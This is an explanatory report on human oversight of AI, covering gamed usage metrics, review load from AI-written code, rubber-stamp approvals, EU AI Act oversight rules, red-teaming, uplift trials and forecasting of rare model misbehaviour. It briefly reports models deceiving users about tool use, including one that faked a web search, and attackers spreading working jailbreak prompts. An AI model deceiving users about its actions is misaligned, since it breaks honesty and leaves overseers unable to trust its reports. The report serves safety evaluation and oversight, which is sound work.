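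Amazon has since switched from counting tokens to counting AI-generated code that proves useful, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. In October it told engineers that if AI doesn't help with their work, "that is a finding, not a failing", and asked them to document why. It also encouraged managers to compare their heaviest and lightest users to learn why some use AI so little and whether the heavy users produce more.

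This approach is sensible because it lets engineers explain reasonable non-use before anyone treats it as underuse. But Amazon has kept its adoption metrics, on the grounds that they correlate well with results. That correlation may weaken once engineers believe their careers depend on the metrics, since they can raise their usage counts without doing better work.

### When output grows faster than review

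An output target is harder to meet through pointless AI use than a usage target, but it can still leave people with too little time to check the AI's work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. The company measured output by counting merged pull requests, which are accepted code changes.

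The developers reached the target after ten months, apparently without cheating. Splitting work into smaller changes would have been the easiest way to inflate the count, but the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, and across the company it fell slightly.

Review changed much more. Proposed changes grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Automated review grew from about 19% of changes to 84%.

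These percentages understate the increase in code that no human reviewed, because the total number of changes also grew. For every 100 changes made before the target, 310 were made in a period of the same length afterwards. The number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase.

The steady revert rate is evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. It is weaker evidence that the missing reviews did no harm, because developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, and a security flaw may go unnoticed for years. He and his colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, but the researchers could not tell whether a fix was to the same code. The automated reviewers may have been good enough to replace some of the human ones.

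Public code projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the paper weighted results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for most of it. Among the contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

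### Compulsory review without time to review

Requiring a person to approve everything, without adding reviewers, can lead people to approve work they haven't read. The software company's records currently show which changes no human reviewed. Under a compulsory rule, each of those changes would have a reviewer's name on it, and the records would no longer show which ones had gone unread.

American health insurance provides an extreme example. In many states, a doctor has to review a claim before an insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. ProPublica reported in 2023 that software at the insurer Cigna flagged claims in which the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis, and that Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and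 described the software as a simple tool for paying doctors faster. The software was much cruder than a language model, but doctors could sign off on a language model's decisions in the same way.

Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so more careful doctors would not have solved the problem. An organisation that sets such a pace may be committing what Parasuraman and Riley called automation abuse, which means automating work without regard for the people involved. The doctor is left only with signing, which the software can't legally do. A usage quota can also be automation abuse if managers set it without asking whether the tool helps. It isn't always, since the medical-device company's quota introduced many people to a tool that some of them later used for real work.

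An auditor looking for automation abuse should start with the number of decisions per reviewer per hour. A clerk who reads 240 words a minute needs 100 seconds to read a 400-word letter, and so can read at most 36 an hour, even without checking any of them against the claim. If the insurer's schedule requires 60, even conscientious clerks have to approve some letters unread.

A near-zero override rate is another sign, but only when combined with an estimate of how often the AI is wrong. Suppose an audit finds mistakes in 2% of the assistant's drafts, and clerks correct or reject 0.1% of all drafts. Even if every intervention was justified, the clerks caught only one in 20 of the faulty drafts. If only 0.1% of drafts contained mistakes, the same override rate could mean that the clerks caught them all.

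The organisation's own targets can also help predict empty use. A manager who has to report how many queries staff send, but not the results, has a reason to accept it. The usage logs may then show counts bunched just above the target and a rush of queries before the deadline, as Gong and colleagues found. Both signs can be checked without reading what employees typed.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

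The AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for hiring people, judging their creditworthiness or pricing their life and health insurance, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. An assistant that checks car repair bills is probably not high-risk.

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, their tendency to over-rely on the system. Once the system is on the market, the provider must collect and analyse data on how it performs throughout its life.

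Under Article 26, a deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, report serious incidents and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

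The rule on automation bias may achieve little by itself, because it concerns reviewers' awareness and not how many mistakes they catch. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) concludes from the experiment by Bo and colleagues that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. A provider could presumably meet most of the duty with a training video and an on-screen notice, and reviewers might still accept as much wrong advice as before.

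The Act also sets no minimum time for a decision. Doctors who sign 3,000 refusals an hour may have all the competence, training and authority that Article 26 requires. A regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to read the file. This seems the most natural reading, but the requirement would be easier to enforce if the Act stated it. The logs would help only if they recorded when a reviewer opened and approved each case, as well as what the AI did.

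### Monitoring reliance means monitoring employees

An employer can't learn whether its staff rely on AI too much without recording what they do. Many employees will reasonably object, especially if the records could affect their pay or help the employer decide whom to replace. The AI Act classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, so software that scored clerks on how carefully they read could face stricter rules than the claims assistant it was meant to make safer. Employers will also have to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them.

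The medical-device company's case shows that such monitoring can reveal a lot but is intrusive. Gong and colleagues could identify wasted queries only because the company had logged the full text of everything employees asked, including personal questions. Headquarters had decided to halve the target without looking at these logs, because branches had reported that staff found 200 queries a month time-consuming and hard to complete. An employer that suspects its quota is the problem should therefore ask staff about it before reading their conversations.

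Young's proposal to report reliance only for groups above a minimum size would partly answer the objection. It works less well when everyone in a group behaves alike. If a team of eight has approved every draft it received, anyone who sees the team's figure knows what each member did. Group reporting also can't replace individual monitoring for misuse, because the insurer has to know whose password the thief stole.

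The insurer could separate the two purposes. Its security staff could examine a clerk's account when there were specific signs of misuse, while her manager saw only pooled figures on acceptance and overrides. The manager would not learn which clerk needed help, but this is a limited loss because a few planted errors per person can't reliably distinguish a careless clerk from an unlucky one. The best way to detect an impossible workload is to divide the number of decisions the team made by the hours it had to make them, which requires no individual records.

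## Predicting who will misuse, over-rely on or neglect a system

Detection starts only after somebody has misused a system, accepted a wrong answer or stopped using the tool, and operators would rather know beforehand. Before release, a provider can estimate how often a system will give harmful help, but not who will ask for it. After release, an operator can try to predict how a particular user will respond to the next recommendation. Researchers have tested forecasts about whole systems much more thoroughly than forecasts about individual people.

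### Testing a model before release

A provider usually begins with adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which people or other AI models try to make the new model do something harmful. One success proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how common it will be, because testers look for the prompts most likely to cause it. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red-teaming has the same limitation.

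The provider also needs to know whether the model's help would make any difference to a criminal. Test scores are a poor guide to this. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model how to produce a virus. Half could use the internet and leading AI models without safety classifiers, while the others had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). These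 numbers are too small to rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate, and the AI group got further through most of the steps.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a very different result for biology tasks done at a computer, where novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A model can supply knowledge, but lab work such as keeping cells alive also takes manual skill.

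Expert opinion could not have replaced the laboratory trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. Their median forecast for the AI group was 27%. Virologists did worst, at 40%, and people with a record of accurate forecasting came closest, at 16%.

A similar trial in cybersecurity also found little clear benefit from AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) tested 157 people on three simulated attacks. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills, but the study's estimates were generally not statistically significant.

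The models in the laboratory and cybersecurity trials are now more than a year old, and much stronger ones have replaced them. These trials take so long that a model may be obsolete before its provider gets the results. The trials also measure what people could do with a model, not how many would want to. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a later trial in which AI raised novices' success rate fivefold. Their median forecast for the chance of a huge human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

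The provider can also run a limited pilot, releasing the model to a small group first. This shows what real users do, but the provider usually picks people it trusts, so a pilot will probably contain less misuse than the full release. It may also end too soon to reveal over-reliance. In Anthropic's test of planted dangerous commands, people refused fewer of them late in a session, so a short pilot could have overstated how careful they were.

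### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a pilot of 10,000 conversations produces no harmful answers. If each conversation independently has probability *p* of going wrong, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean test 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is very close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05,

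p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after 10,000 conversations without a harmful answer, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. That rate would mean 30,000 harmful answers in 100 million uses. To rule out a rate above one in 100 million, the provider would need about 300 million conversations without a harmful answer.

The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. But the limit is too low if the provider misses some failures. If its monitor detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000.

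The conversations also have to be independent. If 100 users have 100 conversations each, and failures depend entirely on who is asking, the provider has tested only 100 people. Up to 3% of all users could then get harmful answers.

### Extrapolating to rarer events

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate the risk of harmful answers even when a test produces none. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question it refused once may still have a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues estimated this chance for every test question, then used the ten highest values to project the highest chance in a much larger set of questions.

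The projection relies on a pattern in the data. Each time the number of questions grows tenfold, the negative logarithm of the highest chance of a harmful answer tends to shrink by the same factor. For example, say the riskiest of 100 questions has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1% chance. The negative natural logarithm falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Two more falls of a third bring it to about 2.0, so the riskiest of 100,000 questions should have about a 13% chance.

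When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is impressive for events that may not have occurred in the test at all, but a forecast of 100 incidents with that accuracy could still mean anywhere from 10 to 1,000. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because checking for harmful help in general took far more computing.

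*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to use 500 samples to estimate a 1-in-10,000 chance that a model will give a harmful answer to a single question. With ordinary sampling, 500 samples would probably include no harmful answers. The method instead samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then corrects for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain answer, each such answer counts as one thousandth of a case.

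Eshra and colleagues instead estimate the probability of a rare event by splitting it into a series of less rare ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long answer, and one in ten of those an extremely long one, the chance of an extremely long answer is 1 in 1,000. They tested this on excessively long and repetitive answers, using artificial prompts. They warn that their probabilities don't estimate how often anything will happen in real use, since that also depends on what people ask.

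### Forecasts checked against real traffic

OpenAI has compared forecasts of a model's misbehavior with its behavior after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They measured how often it misbehaved in each of 20 ways, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about its use of tools. After release, they measured the same rates in real traffic.

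Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where the two methods could be compared, the simulation was right 92% of the time, against 54% for a standard test made of prompts that had caused trouble before.

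For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues could not show that the simulation was more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. The simulation did better mainly where behaviour had changed, which is when a provider most needs a forecast. Its worst error was in predicting how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers may be able to fix.

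Simulating deployment still cannot reliably detect very rare events. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred in at least about 0.003% of traffic. This is also the upper limit that the rule of three gives when 100,000 conversations contain no misbehaviour. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The paper reports that OpenAI now uses simulated deployment before releases, alongside red-teaming and targeted tests.

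All these calculations assume that the failure rate stays the same, but attackers raise it. If one prompt in 10 million gets dangerous help from a model, 100 million prompts written at random would produce about 10 failures. But someone who discovers a prompt that works can send it again or give it to thousands of others. The number of failures then depends on how quickly attackers share the prompt and how quickly the provider blocks it, and tests before release can't measure either of these.

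Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated attackers who don't adapt, and that real attackers may. They suggest also applying their method to live traffic so that the provider can update the forecast as use changes. That would help with gradual changes, but probably not with an attack that spreads overnight.

None of this identifies future offenders. Serious misusers are so rare that most of the people a forecast flagged would be harmless, as with predicting violence. Guru and colleagues' risk score for banned accounts isn't meant as a forecast either.

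### Trust and self-confidence

Over-reliance and underuse are far more common than serious misuse, so an operator has more cases to learn from. The best-known model of how people choose between automation and manual control comes from Lee and Moray, who proposed in 1992 that people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Their participants ran a simulated orange juice plant and could control each of its three parts by hand or automatically. Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2016) add in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* that people who trust themselves more than the automation often do without it.

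A logistic function turns the rule into a probability:

P(use) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[a + k(T − S)]))

Here *T* is the person's trust in the system and *S* is their confidence in doing the task alone, both on a scale from 0 to 10. The constant *k* sets how strongly the difference between *T* and *S* affects the choice, and *a* is a general leaning for or against using the system.

If a clerk at the insurer has a trust of 7 and a self-confidence of 5, and *k* is 0.8 and *a* is 0, the chance that she uses the assistant on the next bill is 83%. If it then misreads a bill and her trust drops to 4, the chance falls to 31%. If she also has a strong habit of using it (*a* is 1), the chance is still 55%. These constants are invented, and the insurer would have to estimate its own from records of what clerks chose.

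People's confidence in their own ability matters because trust in automation alone predicts its use poorly. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reviews earlier studies and reports an average correlation of only 0.15 between how much people trusted automation and how much they depended on it, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in dependence. A clerk who rates her trust in a system at 7 may still work by hand if she rates her confidence in herself at 9. In Patton's own experiments, people with higher trust and lower self-confidence used automation more.

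Practical obstacles can outweigh both. Lee and See note that people may trust a system and intend to use it but not have time to switch it on. The model also predicts only whether somebody will use the system, not whether they should. A clerk with an 83% chance of using the assistant may be over-relying on a bad tool or making good use of an excellent one.

### How trust changes after a failure

Trust usually falls and recovers gradually. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, describe the change with an equation that, leaving out random variation, is

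new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × perceived ability

where *s* sets how quickly a person responds to new evidence. In their model, people also switch between manual and automatic control only when the gap between trust and self-confidence passes a threshold.

The clerk in the table starts with a trust of 8 and a self-confidence of 5, and *s* is 0.5. She changes her method only when the gap between trust and self-confidence favours the other method by more than 1 point. The assistant's ability is 8 when it works and 2 when it is faulty, and she can see its answers even when she works by hand.

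| Day | Assistant | Her trust | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Works | 8.0 | Uses it |
| 1 | Faulty | 5.0 | Uses it |
| 2 | Faulty | 3.5 | Works by hand |
| 3 | Repaired | 5.8 | Works by hand |
| 4 | Works | 6.9 | Uses it |

The same fault makes the clerk over-rely on the assistant on day 1 and underuse it on day 3. Someone who looked at only one of those days might think she was gullible or stubborn.

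Her recovery depends on seeing the assistant work again. Gao and Lee distinguish automation that people can watch without using, such as an air traffic controller's radar, from automation they can judge only by using it, such as a photocopier's sorter. If the clerk sees the assistant's answers only when she opens it, the repair on day 3 gives her no new evidence. In the model, her opinion then drifts back towards her first impression, so a clerk who started out sceptical may never return.

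Gao and Lee's model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in how 24 people used automation in another simulated juice plant. But they tuned some of its settings to fit these data, so the result doesn't show how well the model would predict new people's behaviour.

Small mistakes can also reduce trust beyond the function where they occur. *Experimental studies of trust and human intervention in a process* reports that any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even when it had no effect on the system's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to a separate component. A clerk who catches the assistant misreading a bill may therefore also stop trusting the letters it drafts, but continue to trust the payment software.

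### Predicting the next decision

An operator would benefit most from knowing when a clerk is about to accept a mistaken recommendation. A program that predicts this has to beat a simple baseline. If clerks accept 90% of recommendations, a program that always predicts "accept" is right 90% of the time, and one that is right 91% of the time is barely better. The program should also be tested on clerks whose records were not used to train it, since otherwise it may only have learned that one clerk accepts everything.

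A test of this sort has succeeded with gaze data, though the task was choosing between images, which is quite different from accepting advice about a repair bill. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026), 30 people chose between pairs of AI-generated images while a device tracked their eyes. A program predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data with 75.1% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. However, the program used data from the whole trial, including where people looked last, and the first glance had no predictive value. It may therefore have been detecting decisions as people made them, which would leave little time to intervene.

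Response time looks less promising as a predictor. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people stated a belief, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. The time they took over the first answer did not predict whether they would change it. People who took longer after seeing the advice changed their answers more, but part of that time was spent deciding and moving the slider, so it does little to predict the change in advance.

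A person's past choices are probably the best starting point for predicting their next one. Dzindolet and colleagues recount that some of Lee and Moray's participants favoured manual control and others automation, and that they rarely switched within a session, even after a failure. Predicting that each participant would repeat their last choice would therefore have been right most of the time, and a more complicated program would have to improve on that. No published study seems to make this comparison for new users deciding whether to accept an AI's next recommendation.

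Predicting whether the clerk will accept advice would not be enough to predict over-reliance, because accepting good advice is harmless. The chance of over-reliance on a given bill is the chance that the advice is wrong multiplied by the chance that the clerk accepts it when it is wrong. If the assistant has a 20% chance of being wrong about a blurred bill and she accepts 60% of such mistakes, the risk is 12%. If those figures are 2% and 95% for a clear bill, the risk is 1.9%. The insurer should therefore get a second opinion on the blurred bill, even though the clerk is less likely to accept a mistake there.

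### Who will give up on a useful tool

There is also no good evidence about who will abandon an AI system early. Dzindolet and colleagues propose that people misjudge a tool's value because they compare how reliable they think it is with how reliable they think they are, and can be wrong about both. This at least suggests what to measure.

People tend to overestimate themselves. In one experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, 67% of students ignored an automated aid's decisions even after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

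People can also expect too much of a machine. Before looking for soldiers in 200 pictures, participants predicted that an automated aid would make about 14 errors and that another person would make about 46. An aid that was right 75% of the time would make 50 errors, which would badly disappoint them even if they would have made 80 by themselves. This may help explain why people who see an algorithm make mistakes often turn against it.

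Some people rely on themselves instead of a system for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Some participants explained that a reward ought to depend on their own work. Dzindolet and colleagues also expect people to put in more effort themselves when failure would have serious consequences, and mention Gulf War soldiers who said they had switched off their automated systems. If they are right, the insurer might see the least use of its system on its largest claims.

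The insurer could test this account by asking new clerks, before they start, how many errors they expect from themselves and from the assistant. After three months, it could check whether clerks who expected the assistant to be nearly perfect, and then saw it make an obvious mistake, were more likely to have stopped using it. The insurer needs the survey only if it predicts who will stop better than a simple baseline, such as how often each clerk opened the assistant in the second week.

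Feedback may prevent some of the abandonment. Dzindolet and colleagues report that underuse fell when people learned, during or after the trials, how much better the aid had done. An insurer could give every clerk this information without predicting who needs it.

### Whether individual differences defeat prediction

Parasuraman and Riley wrote in 1997 that large differences between individuals make it hard to predict how people will use automation. This still seems right for someone the operator knows nothing about. Trust alone explains almost none of the variation. The gaze experiment shows that some behaviour is predictable in strangers, but the task was narrow.

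The statement is less convincing for someone whose past choices are known. If people differ a lot but each behaves consistently, the differences make prediction easier once the operator has seen a few of a person's choices. Lee and Moray's participants seem to have behaved this way. It is harder to predict when a consistent person will change, for instance after an obvious mistake or a software update. OpenAI's simulation faced a similar problem with models, since forecasting that a model would behave as before worked well until its behaviour changed.

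### When a score restricts someone's access

A wrong prediction does little harm if it only leads to a second check. It does much more harm if the operator uses it to decide who may use the system, partly because that decision can remove the evidence that would have shown the prediction was wrong.

If the insurer takes the assistant away from a clerk because it predicts she will over-rely on it, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right. If it leaves another clerk out of the training because it predicts she won't use the assistant, she will probably use it less, and the prediction will look correct. Misuse scores have a similar problem. If two groups of customers break the rules equally often but reviewers examine five times as many accounts in one group, they will find about five times as many offenders there. A program that learns from those cases will then send reviewers back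 to the same group.

Even an unbiased detector can treat groups unequally. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 customers, and 1% of the first and 0.1% of the second misuse the system. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate in both groups would flag 90 offenders and 99 innocent people in the first group, and 9 offenders and about 100 innocent people in the second. An innocent customer has the same chance of being flagged in either group, but if the company suspended everyone flagged, 52% of suspensions in the first group and 92% in the second would be wrong. When base rates differ, an imperfect detector with the same recall in both groups generally can't equalise both the false-positive rate and the share of flags that are wrong, so the company has to decide which matters more.

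The signals can also be unfair to some clerks. A clerk who reads slowly because English is her second language may be scored as hesitant if the program measures response time, and an eye condition could distort gaze-tracking data. Before using such a score, the insurer should compare its error rates for these clerks with those for other clerks.

The insurer could learn whether its restrictions are justified by lifting them for a random sample of the clerks its score would exclude. For over-reliance, this is fairly safe if an experienced colleague checks those clerks' work before the insurer pays out any money. If they accept no more wrong advice than other clerks do, the insurer should stop using the score. A provider can't run the same experiment with people it suspects of planning a serious attack, so it will know much less about how many of its restrictions are mistakes.
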